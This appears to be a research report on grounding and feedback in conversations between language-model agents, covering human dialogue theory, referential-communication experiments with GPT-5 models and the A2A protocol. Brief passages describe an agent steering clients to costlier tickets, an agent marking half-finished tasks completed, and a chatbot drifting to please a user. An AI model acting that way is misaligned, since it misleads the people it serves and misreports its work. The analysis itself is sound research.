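# Grounding, feedback and behavioural drift when language model agents talk to each other without humans

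## What are grounding and feedback, and how do language model agents hold a conversation?

In the study of conversation, grounding is the process by which speakers make sure they have understood one another well enough for their current purpose. Their common ground is what they take to be mutually understood and accepted. Feedback is any signal that shows a speaker whether a message was clear, acceptable or wrong, such as a nod, an "mm", a question in return or a correction.

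A language model agent is a model that has a goal and instructions, often has tools such as a web search or a booking system, and acts over several steps. Developers connect agents so that one can negotiate with another, check its work or hand it tasks, and in many of these set-ups no person reads or replies during the exchange. An agent-agent conversation can fail through misunderstanding or through behavioural drift, which is a growing departure from the role, goal or limits that an agent started with. The best account of how a conversation stays on course comes from research on people, most of it decades older than the models.

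### Presentation, acceptance and repair

When one person says something in a conversation, the two may have to check that the other has understood it before they move on. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) illustrates this with a recorded exchange between two people it calls Alan and Barbara. Alan asks whether Barbara and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers "no". Alan had spoken the whole question in his first turn, but he had not yet succeeded in asking it, because Barbara had not caught the end.

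A contribution to a conversation has two phases. The speaker presents an utterance for the partner to consider, and the partner accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. Both continue until each believes, and believes that the other believes, that the partner has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Clark and Brennan call this the grounding criterion. How much evidence is enough depends on the purpose of the conversation. Gossip needs little checking, but callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70% of the time.

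Clark and Brennan think people want more than the absence of complaint, which several earlier theories assumed was enough, since a speaker who waited only for signs of trouble would often treat things as agreed with little justification. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, list five kinds of positive evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest: continued attention, the start of a relevant next turn (such as an answer to a question), an acknowledgement ("uh huh"), a demonstration (such as a paraphrase), and a word-for-word repetition. The first speaker has to accept each acceptance in turn, which could go on for ever. Clark and Schaefer argue that each round needs weaker evidence than the one before, so the chain soon ends with somebody moving on.

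Repair means noticing a misunderstanding and correcting it within the conversation. Sometimes the listener starts it, as Barbara did. Repair is harder when the listener doesn't know anything is wrong. Clark and Schaefer found an example in a collection of secretly recorded British conversations. A man asks who evaluates a property, and a woman replies that it is whoever you ask, the surveyor for the building society. Her answer is fluent and relevant, but he learns from it that she took "evaluates" to mean a formal valuation, when he had the asking price in mind. "No, I meant who decides what price it'll go on the market," he says. She tries again ("whatever people will pay"), and he accepts this by going on to ask why Chetwynd Road was so cheap.

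The questioner corrected the misunderstanding in the third turn. He could not have done so sooner, because he needed the woman's answer to see how she had understood his question. He also had to know what he had meant and care that she had understood it differently.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, explain why people do not avoid such trouble by phrasing everything perfectly the first time. They argue that partners minimise the work they do together, from the start of a contribution to its acceptance, and not just the speaker's or the listener's share. This is the principle of least collaborative effort. In one of their examples, a visitor says he is staying until Monday, the other person checks whether he means a week from tomorrow, and he says yes. The rough phrase and quick check take the pair less effort than a flawless description would have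 taken the speaker. The principle also explains why people prefer to correct themselves, because a correction by the other person usually takes extra turns.

### Grounding acts

Clark and Schaefer's model works better for analysing a finished conversation than for deciding what to say during one. Traum's *Computational Models of Grounding in Collaborative Systems* gives an example in which one speaker tells another to move a boxcar to Corning, and then to load it with oranges. The two instructions form a single contribution if the listener says "ok" only at the end, but two contributions if the listener says "ok" after each. After the first instruction, nobody can tell which it will be, yet a computer program taking part in the conversation has to choose its next move at that point.

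Traum had worked out an alternative in his doctoral thesis, *A Computational Theory of Grounding in Natural Language Conversation* (1994), and built it into a dialogue system called TRAINS. He treats each utterance as performing one or more of seven grounding acts: initiate, continue, acknowledge, repair, request repair, request acknowledgement and cancel. The program keeps a record of each unit of content and updates the record after every act. It marks a newly initiated unit as grounded once the partner acknowledges it. If the partner requests a repair instead, the original speaker has to supply one and the partner has to acknowledge the repaired version before the unit is grounded. Cancelling a unit leaves it permanently ungrounded.

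The conversation about the property shows why "grounded" can only be provisional. The man's question initiates a unit and the woman's mistaken answer acknowledges it, so at that point the question would be recorded as grounded. He then reopens it with a repair, "no, I meant". Traum calls the grounded state a current best guess for this reason.

He also disputes the ranking of evidence. He argues that a paraphrase is usually better evidence of understanding than a repetition, because a person can repeat words without understanding them. His more serious objection is that relevant next turns vary in how much they show. A short answer that makes no sense without the question is strong evidence that the speaker heard and understood it, but a remark that would have fitted just as well had the partner never spoken is hardly evidence of anything. Checking whether a reply depends on what the partner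 said is also a useful test for language models, which readily generate fluent, on-topic text.

Traum acknowledges that his scheme covers only two speakers and treats content as either grounded or not. Jokinen and Traum (2026), in *Computational Models of Conversational Grounding*, lecture slides from a summer school in August, use a finer scale, on which material that a partner has repeated back ranks above material that a partner has only acknowledged. The slides also report a 2024 test of whether language models can recognise grounding in 26 text conversations with 669 turns. GPT-3.5-Turbo mostly identified explicit signals such as "OK" and "great", but easily confused implicit acceptance with requests for clarification, since both can take the form of a question. The smallest model, Llama-8B, had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) of 0.54 when given one turn of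 the conversation, but only 0.38 when given all of them. GPT-4o and Llama-70B coped better with longer input. All of these models are now old, and the slides give no figures on this task for newer ones. The test also measured how well models label somebody else's conversation, which is a different skill from grounding their own.

### Partners converge on wording

When people talk about the same things repeatedly, grounding visibly affects their vocabulary. In *Saying what you mean in dialogue*, Garrod and Anderson (1987) had pairs of Glasgow students play a computer maze game from separate rooms. Each player could see only their own position. Gates blocked some of the paths, and to change the gates, a player had to find out where their partner was and guide them onto a switch that only the player giving directions could see. Over 56 games, the players produced 1,396 descriptions of locations.

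The descriptions varied widely from pair to pair. The most common method, at 36.8% of the total, was to lead the listener along a path ("go two along and two up"). Other players used coordinates, sometimes in a code such as "C 4". One pair might use "row" only for vertical lines of boxes, and another only for horizontal ones. Within any stretch of a single dialogue, though, partners were very consistent. If one said "third row two along", the other would typically answer in the same form. Garrod and Anderson conclude that speakers rely on temporary local conventions, set up as they talk, as much as on the general conventions of English. Researchers have since tested language models on versions of the same maze task.

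Shared wording also gets shorter. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs seated two students on either side of a screen, each with the same 12 cards showing abstract figures, and asked one to get the other to arrange them in a given order. Over repeated trials of this kind, a description that both have accepted can shrink to a label. The label works because of the longer descriptions before it, so a newcomer who has not heard them may well be lost. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) report that experiments have confirmed this collaborative account's predictions about repeated references to objects and about how partners' understanding differs from that of overhearers.

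### How two agents exchange messages

In a conversation between agents, each agent's language model receives text and generates a continuation. Between messages, the model retains nothing of the conversation, so an ordinary program, which developers often call a harness or orchestrator, has to send it the whole conversation so far each time. All the text that a model receives when it writes a message is its context.

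The context begins with the system prompt, which contains instructions setting out the agent's role and goal. The messages so far come next. If the agent has tools, it can write a request in a fixed form, for example to look up the price of a room. The harness runs the request and adds the result to that agent's context, so the partner learns of the result only if the agent mentions it.

The harness also controls turn-taking. In the simplest arrangement, it prompts the first agent for a message, copies it into the second agent's context, prompts the second agent for a reply, and repeats this until it reaches a maximum number of turns or an agent writes an agreed closing phrase. With three or more agents, the harness follows a fixed order, or another model picks the next speaker. If a conversation exceeds the amount of text a model accepts, the harness has to drop or summarise older messages.

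Each message also carries a label. Developers train chat models on conversations in which the person's messages are labelled "user" and the model's are labelled "assistant". The format usually has no label for another agent, so when two models talk, the harness labels each model's own messages "assistant" and its partner's "user". Suppose one agent books a room for a customer and another sells rooms for a hotel. Both receive the same three messages, labelled as follows.

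| Text | Label in the customer's agent's context | Label in the hotel's agent's context |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you have a double room for Friday?" | assistant | user |
| "Yes, at 140 euros a night." | user | assistant |
| "Could you do it for 120?" | assistant | user |

Both agents see the same messages, but with the "user" and "assistant" labels reversed. Above these messages, each agent has a system prompt that the other never sees. The customer's agent might have a spending limit there, and the hotel's agent a lowest acceptable price. Each agent receives its partner's messages under the "user" label, which during training marked requests from a person it was supposed to help. Unless the system prompt or the messages reveal it, the customer's agent cannot tell that the "user" is a program working for the other side. This arrangement is one suspected cause of echoing, in which an agent drops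 its own role and speaks as its partner's would. Some developers put a name in front of every message or keep one transcript for all the agents, which makes it clearer who is speaking, though the model's own output still normally goes under "assistant".

Clark and Brennan's account of how a medium shapes grounding fits conversations between language model agents fairly well. It helps that messages arrive in order and can be reread. But the agents have no gaze, tone of voice or well-timed "mm" to go by, and a bare acknowledgement takes a whole turn. Each message also arrives complete, so the partner cannot interrupt a mistaken instruction halfway through. When partners do not produce and receive messages at the same time, as with letters and e-mail, Clark and Brennan expect people to prepare their messages more carefully and rely less on others to correct them. Agents may not do the same,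 because the prediction rests on people's dislike of unnecessary effort, while the length and care of a model's message depend on its training and instructions.

### Other senses of "grounding" and "alignment"

Anikina, Leippert and Ostermann, in *Building Common Ground in Dialogue*, distinguish communicative grounding, which is the subject here, from symbol grounding, which links words to objects, images or documents. The second meaning is more common in language technology, where a "grounded" answer is usually one that a document or database supports. Jokinen and Traum mention a chatbot that listed San Francisco restaurants when asked about the Tokyo waterfront. The person and the chatbot may have agreed on what the question was, but the answer was still false, and acknowledgements such as "uh huh" would not have corrected it.

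"Alignment" has at least three meanings that matter for conversations between agents. In research on dialogue, it means a likeness between partners. The book chapter *The Challenge of Dialogue*, for example, describes players in Garrod and Anderson's maze game as becoming aligned once they understand the situation in the same way and use the same language for it. In multi-agent research, it often means that the agents' goals are compatible. In AI safety, it usually means that training has brought a model's behaviour into line with what people intend.

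Agents can share meanings without having compatible goals. The hotel's agent and the customer's agent may agree exactly on what "a double room for Friday" means, while one wants a higher price and the other a lower one. Even if both are well trained to do what people ask, they will still be at odds, because the people they act for have conflicting interests. Developers who let agents talk unsupervised often assume, without checking, that the agents share meanings and have compatible goals. This report uses the term "assumed alignment" for that assumption.

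## What is lost when no human is in the conversation?

People who talk to a chatbot usually know roughly what they want, so they can object when a reply doesn't match it. The man in the conversation about property prices did this when he said "No, I meant". Two agents talking to each other can check replies only against their written instructions. If the instructions left something out, the person who could have supplied it is not in the conversation.

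### Sources of feedback

The table compares what a person can contribute with what agents have in its place.

| Feedback | With a person in the conversation | Between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | The person knows what they meant and can reject a wrong reading | The partner can object, but only on the basis of its own context |
| Answer to a question | The person can state a preference that nobody wrote down | The partner can answer from its instructions, or guess |
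| Refusal, change of topic, leaving | The person can do any of these at any point | The partner may refuse, but otherwise the exchange runs until a turn limit or closing phrase |
| Evidence of an action | The person can look for themselves | A tool result, such as a booking number |
| Verdict on the work | The person compares it with what they wanted | Tests and automated judges compare it with written criteria |

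A tool result is often the most reliable evidence agents have, because it comes from outside the conversation. But it shows only that an action took place. Suppose the customer in the hotel example wants a room for Friday of next week, and the hotel's agent takes "Friday" to mean this week. It books the room, receives a confirmation number, and tells the customer's agent that the room is booked for Friday. The number is genuine and nothing in the message conflicts with the customer's request, so the conversation can end with a room booked for the wrong week.

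A full date in the message would expose the mistake if the customer's agent checked it against a date in its own instructions. If the customer had written only "Friday", the agent would have nothing to check against. Tests and automated judges have a similar limit. A test covers the conditions a developer thought of, and a judge, usually another language model, compares the result with a list of criteria. Either could catch a booking with no date, but neither could detect a booking for the wrong Friday unless somebody had written down the right date.

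Seeing a partner's actions helps. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) paired 40 people with GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, on a puzzle. A helper who could see a target pattern told a worker which four of 24 pieces to place and where. In half the sessions, the helper also received a picture of the worker's board whenever the worker reported a move. Pairs completed significantly more patterns correctly in those sessions.

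The pairs without pictures could rely only on words, but they did not use significantly more words than the pairs with pictures. In an earlier version of the puzzle, by Gergle and others, human pairs made up for a missing view by confirming more often and describing things in more detail. Gergle's team also found that a view of the board can keep partners informed about the state of the task even when it does not support grounding, for instance because they see the board from different perspectives. Similarly, a tool result may inform agents about the state of the task without supporting grounding.

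### Who corrects misunderstandings between people and models?

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) measured how people and models share the work of grounding. It compared conversations from Bing Chat and WildChat (a public collection of chats with OpenAI models) with those in MultiWOZ, where a person plays the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled each turn, and its labels matched the researchers' own fairly well (F1 score of 0.75).

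When the assistant was a model, 18% of people's turns repaired a misunderstanding and another 5% reworded an earlier request. With a human assistant, the figures were 3% and 4%. Requests for clarification made up 6% of people's turns with models, but only 2% of the models' turns. The paper bases its headline finding, that models are three times less likely to clarify, on these last two figures.

The human assistants in MultiWOZ also asked for clarification in only 2% of their turns, so a low rate is not a fault in itself. The requests in the three collections also differ, which makes direct comparison difficult. Stronger evidence comes from how often people had to correct the models afterwards and what the models did instead of asking. The models gave more than the person had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. Users asked 15.6 times as many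 follow-up questions as the models did, compared with 1.7 times as many when the assistant was human.

Attempts to fix a failure also tended to follow one another. In WildChat, the probability that a person's turn was such an attempt was 0.12 at the start of a conversation, but 0.30 if the previous turn had also been an attempt. In Bing Chat, it rose from 0.08 to 0.32. This may be partly because difficult requests stay difficult. Some people abandoned the conversation and started again. Among WildChat users with several sessions, 10.7% of sessions repeated or corrected a request from the previous half hour. Another agent in the person's place does none of this unless a developer has provided for it.

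To test models directly, Shaikh and colleagues built RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 opening requests from WildChat. Some are too vague to answer well, such as a block of code with no question. Others call for a follow-up question, and the rest are clear enough to answer at once. A model scores a point if it asks the right kind of question, or asks none when none is needed. GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several others averaged 23%, below the 33% that random choice would give. They scored 96% on the clear requests and 2% on all the others.

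The models could ask questions when prompted to. Shaikh and colleagues trained a small model to predict which requests would lead to trouble, and used its predictions to decide when to add an instruction to clarify or follow up. With these instructions, Llama 3.1 8B reached 54%.

Newer models ask clarifying questions more often. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether assistants leave decisions to their users, the average score for asking such questions was 24.2%, and 12 older models scored under 10%. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, the newest models in the test, scored between 62.2% and 81.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, scored 66.9%, but its score dropped after almost any addition to the request, even an instruction to act as a helpful assistant. Agents nearly always run with such instructions, so a model's score in a plain chat may overstate how often it would ask as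 an agent. Other models were not as sensitive to these additions.

The claim that people do most of the work of repairing misunderstandings therefore holds well for models from 2023 to early 2025. By late 2025, the best models were doing much more of the questioning at the start of a conversation. Neither benchmark measures whether these models notice a misunderstanding several turns later.

### The basket-matching experiment

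Chat logs always include a person, so they cannot show what models do without one. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested every combination of people and models in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*. LVLMs (large vision-language models) accept images as well as text.

The task closely follows the card-matching experiment by Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs. A director sees pictures of 12 baskets in a set order and describes them one at a time by text chat. A matcher has the same pictures, mixed with a few extra ones, and has to pick out the right 12 and put them in the same order. Both can write as many messages as they like. They play four rounds in the same roles, with the same baskets in a new order each time. Most of the baskets have no obvious name, so the partners have to work out how to refer to them.

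The model was GPT-5.2, OpenAI's newest at the time, on its lowest reasoning setting. Zeng and colleagues instructed it to be concise but informative, to ask when a description was unclear and to confirm placements. It received all the messages so far. The 103 human participants knew that their partner would be either a person or an AI, but not which.

| Director and matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Change in accuracy per round | Effort |
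|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 32 | 80% | Up 4.0 points | Low at first, then about 75 fewer words each round |
| Model and model | 18 | 92% | Down 5.3 points | About three times the words of human pairs in round 1, with no decrease |
| Model and human | 17 | 85% | Down 15.3 points | About twice the words of human pairs, with no significant decrease |
| Human and model | 22 | Lowest of the four | No significant change | Highest of the four, with slightly fewer turns by the end |

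Accuracy is the share of the 12 baskets put in the right place. Human pairs became more accurate and faster. By the third round, one pair had settled on "scary rodent" as the name for a basket, and a director in another pair referred to "the one we worked hard on last time".

Pairs of models started more accurate than people, but their accuracy fell from 92% to 77% by the fourth round. They used about 1,350 words in the first round and 1,380 in the last. One director, the model that describes the baskets, described a picnic basket in as much detail in round 4 as in round 1. Directors sometimes added new details to a description that had already worked, described the wrong basket or went through the baskets in the wrong order.

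The matchers typically accepted a description by repeating all of it, and often asked for confirmation as well. The transcripts support Traum's doubts about repetition as evidence of understanding. Sometimes a matcher asked for confirmation, received a suitable answer and still chose the wrong basket. In another case, a director described a dark oval basket when the target was the picnic basket. The matcher repeated the description but placed the picnic basket correctly.

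When a model directed and a person was the matcher, accuracy fell nearly three times as fast as it did between two models. In one game, the director described the wrong basket in round 3, and in round 4 it described a basket that the person had already placed. When the person pointed this out, the model replied "Got it", but then said the basket was correct for the current position, which led to another error. Some people asked questions at first, then appeared to give up.

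It is hard to tell what causes the trouble in the mixed pairs, because people and models may describe baskets differently, or the person may lose patience. Neither explanation applies to two copies of GPT-5.2, whose descriptions still failed to get shorter. So a model can keep repeating itself at length even when no human is confusing it.

They also show how a conversation can go wrong without anybody reacting. When two models were paired, they kept confirming each other's messages as their accuracy dropped. People in mixed pairs, by contrast, questioned vague descriptions and objected to wrong ones. Afterwards, matchers who had worked with a model director rated the improvement in their collaboration at 2.12 out of 5, compared with 4.88 for matchers with a human director.

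The drop in accuracy may be largely due to the set-up. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had the partners in each pair take turns describing ten abstract figures over five rounds, and told them after each choice whether it was right. Accuracy rose from 56% in the first round to 99% by the fourth for pairs of GPT-5 models, and from 81% to 93% by the fifth for human pairs. Mixed pairs started at 54% and reached only about 70%. As in the basket experiment, the models' descriptions barely got shorter, from 58 words to 56, while people's shrank from 20 to 6.

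Researchers from both teams then looked for the reason. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) ran 40 basket games between copies of the same model, either GPT-5.2 or the newer GPT-5.5. This time, the context included the pictures from every earlier round, with the right and wrong placements marked. Accuracy stayed high in every condition.

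In the first experiment, the models did not receive the old pictures again. Their instructions also described the feedback from earlier rounds as showing "DIFFERENT baskets", although the same 12 baskets appeared in every round. The new instructions made clear that the baskets were the same. They also gave the matcher a clearer view of its own board, so the experiment cannot show which change kept accuracy high.

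The long descriptions did carry over to the new experiment. When told to be concise but informative, GPT-5.2 pairs used about 1,250 words a round and GPT-5.5 pairs about 710, and these counts fell only modestly over time. A second set of instructions, which called for descriptions "AS SHORT AS POSSIBLE", with one or two words in later rounds, cut the total word count by 63% for GPT-5.2 and 76% for GPT-5.5. Accuracy in the last round was 92.5% for GPT-5.2 and 97.5% for GPT-5.5.

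Zeng, Paige and colleagues conclude that these models can produce short shared labels when told to, but do not do so on their own. The two sets of instructions also differed in other ways, such as output format, so the demand for brevity may not explain the whole difference.

### Training for human partners

Developers train chat models mainly to answer people. A human partner has a goal, judges the replies and, in the chat logs, makes most of the corrections. A model can therefore do well by answering at once and leaving the person to object. When two such models talk to each other, each may rely on the other to object. The experiments described so far do not isolate this effect, but the RIFTS results, in which models answered vague requests without asking any questions, are consistent with it.

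Length is a clearer case. Shaikh and colleagues note that critics say reward models, which score replies during training, favour long ones. A person can skim a long reply or ask for a shorter one. In the basket games, the matcher model instead repeated the whole description back, making the exchange even longer.

Jones and colleagues point out that models have no natural equivalent of people's wish to save effort. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) further trained models on examples of people developing shorthand. The models improved, including on tasks unlike the training examples, but remained below human level. Hua and colleagues caution that the training teaches the pattern in the data without the human incentives behind it. Another approach is to give models an incentive to be brief. Jones and colleagues cite an experiment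 by Vaduguru and others in which models began to form shared expressions with human listeners after training that rewarded success and penalised length.

GPT-5 did far better at describing and identifying abstract figures with a copy of itself than with a person, which counts against the idea that models are bad partners for each other. Jones and colleagues suggest that the two copies interpreted the figures in similar ways because they had the same architecture, training data and instructions. By default, models mostly described shapes and angles, while 68% of the descriptions in human pairs were analogies such as "the ice skater". When the researchers told GPT-5 to use short analogies too, model pairs still did very well, but pairs of a model and a person remained less accurate than human pairs, so the difference in style cannot fully explain their lower accuracy.

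Two different models may not have this advantage. In small follow-up tests, Zeng, Li and colleagues paired GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro on the basket task, and accuracy fell to 50% by the last round whichever model was the director. When they paired GPT-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.5, final accuracy was 8% with Claude as the matcher and 63% with Claude as the director. Each pairing played only one or two games, so the figures are rough, but all four pairings ended below the 77% average for two copies of GPT-5.2.

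This matters for agents that act for different companies, since they may well run on different models. Two copies of the same model may instead misread an instruction in the same way, and then neither has any reason to question it.

### When human feedback makes things worse

People can also push a model off course. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) illustrates this with an imagined conversation. A user has to write a report by the next morning explaining a serious mistake they made at work, but tells a chatbot that they are tired and don't want to write it. The chatbot already has a good deal of information about the user's job and manager in its context. It treats the refusal as a need for an easier way to finish the report, and keeps offering one. The user gives in, finishes in half an hour and tells the chatbot how pleased they are.

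Yao separates what a message states from what a system infers about it from the rest of the context. Each reply is based partly on such an inference, then stays in the context and influences the next one. When the user says something like "You understand me so well", the approval reinforces the pattern. As the conversation grows, earlier inferences can come to matter more than the latest message, so even a plain refusal may change little. Meanwhile, the user may find the system more and more helpful, which makes the drift hard to notice.

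Yao presents no new data for this theory, and assumes that the system selects replies to keep the user talking. But Yao cites a simulation by Chandra and others in which a perfectly rational user, who updates their beliefs after every reply, can still come to believe something false. This suggests that the user's emotions and unclear goals are not the only source of trouble, but it does not show how often real conversations drift.

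There is more direct evidence that people sometimes fail to correct a model. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), people can feel better understood after answering clarifying questions and become more willing to accept a recommendation that still has unresolved problems. Poelitz and colleagues cite research by Corti and Gillespie in which people were less likely to repair a misunderstanding when they believed their partner was an AI. Human feedback can correct a conversation only if the person notices the problem and bothers to point it out.

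Part of the process Yao describes does not need a person. An agent's earlier messages still stay in its context and influence what it writes next, and its partner can supply the approval. In the basket games, the models readily gave approval even when the description was wrong. Without a person, however, there is no tired user who can end the conversation by closing the chat window.

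## What do agents rely on in place of feedback?

Developers who connect agents know that no human will be there to object, so they try to settle in advance what a person would otherwise settle during the conversation. They write instructions and procedures, put one agent in charge of the others, set up shared records and specify a format for messages.

### Instructions, procedures, coordinators and records

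The simplest substitute is the system prompt, which can give an agent a role, a goal, and rules for when to stop or refuse. Neither agent sees the other's prompt, so differences between the prompts can go unnoticed. For example, if one developer's prompt includes local tax in "total price" and another's does not, both agents can follow their instructions exactly and still agree on a price that their customers will dispute.

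A fixed work procedure also prescribes what each agent does, in which order, and what it hands over. A well-known early example is MetaGPT, a system for writing software that Hong and colleagues introduced in 2023. One agent, in the role of product manager, turns the user's request into a requirements document. An architect turns that into a design, a project manager divides up the work, an engineer writes the code and a quality engineer tests it. Hong and colleagues took this sequence from the operating procedures of human software companies and had the agents exchange structured documents instead of chatting freely.

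Fixed headings make a missing section easy to spot, and running the code gives the engineer some evidence from outside the conversation. But if the product manager misunderstood the user, every later agent would work from that mistake, and tests based on the same requirements document would still pass.

Developers can also put one agent in charge. This coordinating agent is a language model, unlike the harness that passes messages between agents. It divides up the task, instructs the worker agents, reads their reports and decides what happens next. It can do some of what a person would do, such as rejecting a report or detecting that two workers have made conflicting assumptions. But its information about what the user wants usually comes from the original request. If it misinterprets that request, it passes the same error to every worker, and their results will agree with one another despite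 the error.

Shared records, such as a common file or task list, help when an agent would otherwise miss a message. In MetaGPT, agents publish their documents to a common pool, and each agent picks out the ones its role needs. But two agents can read the same entry differently. If one writes a deadline of "3/4" to mean 3 April and the other reads it as 4 March, the first may take the second's silence for agreement.

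### One task in the Agent2Agent protocol

Agents from different companies need common rules before they can exchange work. Google published one set, the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), in April 2025. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that the protocol's maintainers froze version 1.0 in March 2026 and that more than 150 organisations support it. A2A covers work that one agent delegates to another, while a separate standard, the Model Context Protocol, covers an agent's use of tools.

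The A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes a short example in which one agent, the client, asks another to book a flight. The task goes as follows, including the preliminary steps that the specification sets out elsewhere.

1. The client fetches the other agent's "card", a file at a fixed place on its web domain. The card contains the agent's name, a description of its skills, the connections it supports and the kind of credentials it requires.
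2. The client obtains credentials by some route outside the protocol and attaches them to every request.
3. It sends a message with a unique ID, the role "user" and the text "Book me a flight".
4. The serving agent opens a task, gives it an ID and sets its state to "input required". It asks where the client would like to fly from and to.
5. The client replies "From San Francisco to New York" and includes the task ID, so that the serving agent can match the answer to the request.
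6. The printed example ends there. The serving agent would normally set the state to "working", then to "completed", and attach the result, such as a ticket.

Nobody has mentioned a date. A competent booking agent would ask for one, but the A2A protocol allows it to choose a date itself and mark the task completed. In another of the specification's examples, a client asks "What is the weather today?" and receives a completed task with a forecast of sunshine and a high of 75°F, although neither message names a place. The examples illustrate the format, and a real agent might know the place from elsewhere, but both exchanges are valid under the protocol.

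| | What A2A fixes | What A2A leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Where to find the card and which fields it has | Whether the description is accurate, and whether the client understands it as intended |
| Format | The structure of messages, which can carry text, files or structured data | What the words in the text mean |
| Task status | Nine states, and which of them allow further messages | Whether the completed task is the one the client wanted |
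| Authentication | That the serving agent checks credentials on every request | Whether the authenticated party wants the same outcome |

Some of these rules do help with grounding. Setting a task to "input required" is much like a request for repair, one of Traum's grounding acts. The client can also try to cancel a task. Task IDs can settle what a word refers to. *A2A protocol*, a post on Google's developer forum, gives the example of a user who asks one agent for a flight and a hotel room, then writes "Book it for the 19th of this month". Attaching the hotel task's ID to the message shows that "it" means the room.

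However, the serving agent can ask only about problems it notices, so it will not ask about an ambiguous request if it sees only one possible reading. The A2A Project's *Life of a Task*, a guide to an earlier version of the protocol, makes the serving agent responsible for resolving ambiguity or finding missing information, on the grounds that it is the expert on its own work.

The client also has no standard way to accept a result. In Clark and Schaefer's account, a contribution is complete once the partner has accepted it, but in A2A the agent that did the work declares it complete. The guide calls the client the real judge of whether a result is acceptable, but the client has to track that judgement outside the protocol.

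A completed task accepts no more messages, which matters when the client discovers a misunderstanding from the result, as the man asking about property prices did from the woman's answer. To write "No, I meant Friday of next week", the client has to open a new task and refer back to the old one, which stays marked as completed. The A2A Project's rule is useful because other programs can rely on a finished task not changing. But the first booking still stands unless the new task cancels it.

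A serving agent can bring a person back in by pausing a task when it needs authorisation, such as human approval before a destructive action. If its client is another agent, that agent can pass the request to its own client, and so on until it reaches somebody who can decide. This gives people control over actions that an agent recognises as needing approval, but an agent that has misunderstood a harmless-looking booking has no reason to pause.

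### An earlier attempt to define meaning

Earlier researchers tried to standardise the meaning of messages as well as their format. FIPA-ACL, a language from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, became a standard in 2002. It has 22 message types, including "request", "agree", "refuse" and "not understood". For each type, the standard states in formal logic what must be true of the sender and what effect the sender wants.

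To send an "inform" message, for example, an agent must believe the statement in it and must not believe that the receiver already has a view on it. The sender intends the receiver to believe the statement too. "Agree" means the sender will carry out an action, while "confirm" tells a receiver who is unsure that something is true. A language model that writes "Confirmed" in plain English could mean either. A FIPA message can also name an ontology, an agreed set of definitions for terms such as "room" or "price".

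The weakness of this approach is that nobody can check an agent's beliefs from outside. Munindar Singh made this objection in *Agent Communication Languages* (1998) and proposed instead defining messages by the public commitments they create. The problem is worse with language models, because it is unclear what would count as one believing a statement. The ontology only works if somebody writes it and both sides apply it the same way.

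A2A can let agents describe their skills in plain text, without a formal dictionary, probably because language models can interpret ordinary words. This makes it much easier to connect agents that have never worked together, but it brings back the ambiguity that formal definitions were meant to remove.

### What assumed alignment consists of

With instructions and protocols in place, developers still assume several things, including that the agents share meanings. This assumption is often reasonable for common words, since models learn from much the same text. It is riskier for expressions that depend on someone's circumstances, such as "today", "nearby" or "the usual room".

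Agents also rely on the assumption that their goals are compatible. An A2A card names the organisation that provides an agent, but has no field for whose interests the agent serves. For example, a flight-booking agent might work for an airline that earns more from some tickets than others. It could ask clear questions and have valid credentials, yet still steer the client towards the more expensive tickets.

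Developers also assume that agents report truthfully. A2A's designers deliberately treat the agent at the other end as opaque. As Ghumare explains, the client gets a card, a task ID and a series of states, but has no access to the other agent's tools, memory or plan. The serving agent may give a false report without lying, for instance by misreading an error message or marking a task completed after doing half of it. The client can inspect a result such as a file, but it may have to rely on the other agent's report that a hotel has noted a late arrival.

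Finally, agents assume that "confirmed" proves understanding. *Dialogue is the Plan* (İnan, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which one agent tells another, "Schedule it for 2 PM," and the second replies, "Confirmed." The exchange looks successful, but each agent has wrongly assumed that they are in the same time zone. If one is working for somebody in London and the other for somebody in New York, their calendar entries will usually be five hours apart.

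Both agents are trying to arrange the meeting, and "Confirmed" is an honest reply. The only problem is that they take "2 PM" to be in different time zones. The reply doesn't reveal this because it would fit either one. A2A requires every timestamp that the protocol itself generates to be in Coordinated Universal Time, so the task record could show to the millisecond when the second agent confirmed, even though the "2 PM" in the message text had no time zone.

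### Dialogue as part of planning

İnan and colleagues blame such failures partly on how developers build agents. Many agents do most of their reasoning privately and use language only to give instructions or report results. İnan and colleagues call this the interface view. An agent built this way decides what "2 PM" means before it writes or answers a message, so the conversation cannot change the plan.

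They argue that conversation should be part of planning. On this view, two agents have a joint plan only once both have accepted the same version of it, and asking a question is an action the planner can choose, like making a booking.

İnan and colleagues appeal to the principle of least collaborative effort, under which partners don't have to settle every detail first, because a rough phrase is efficient as long as they can easily repair it. They object that current agents accept the rough phrase and then act on a default interpretation without checking it.

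Their first proposal is to give clarification a measurable value, so that an agent can compare asking a question with acting at once. The agent should ask when its uncertainty about what its partner intends passes a threshold. Some older dialogue systems, such as RavenClaw, kept understanding separate from acting so that they could reason about when asking was better. In the scheduling example, the second agent would ask which time zone the first one meant before changing the calendar.

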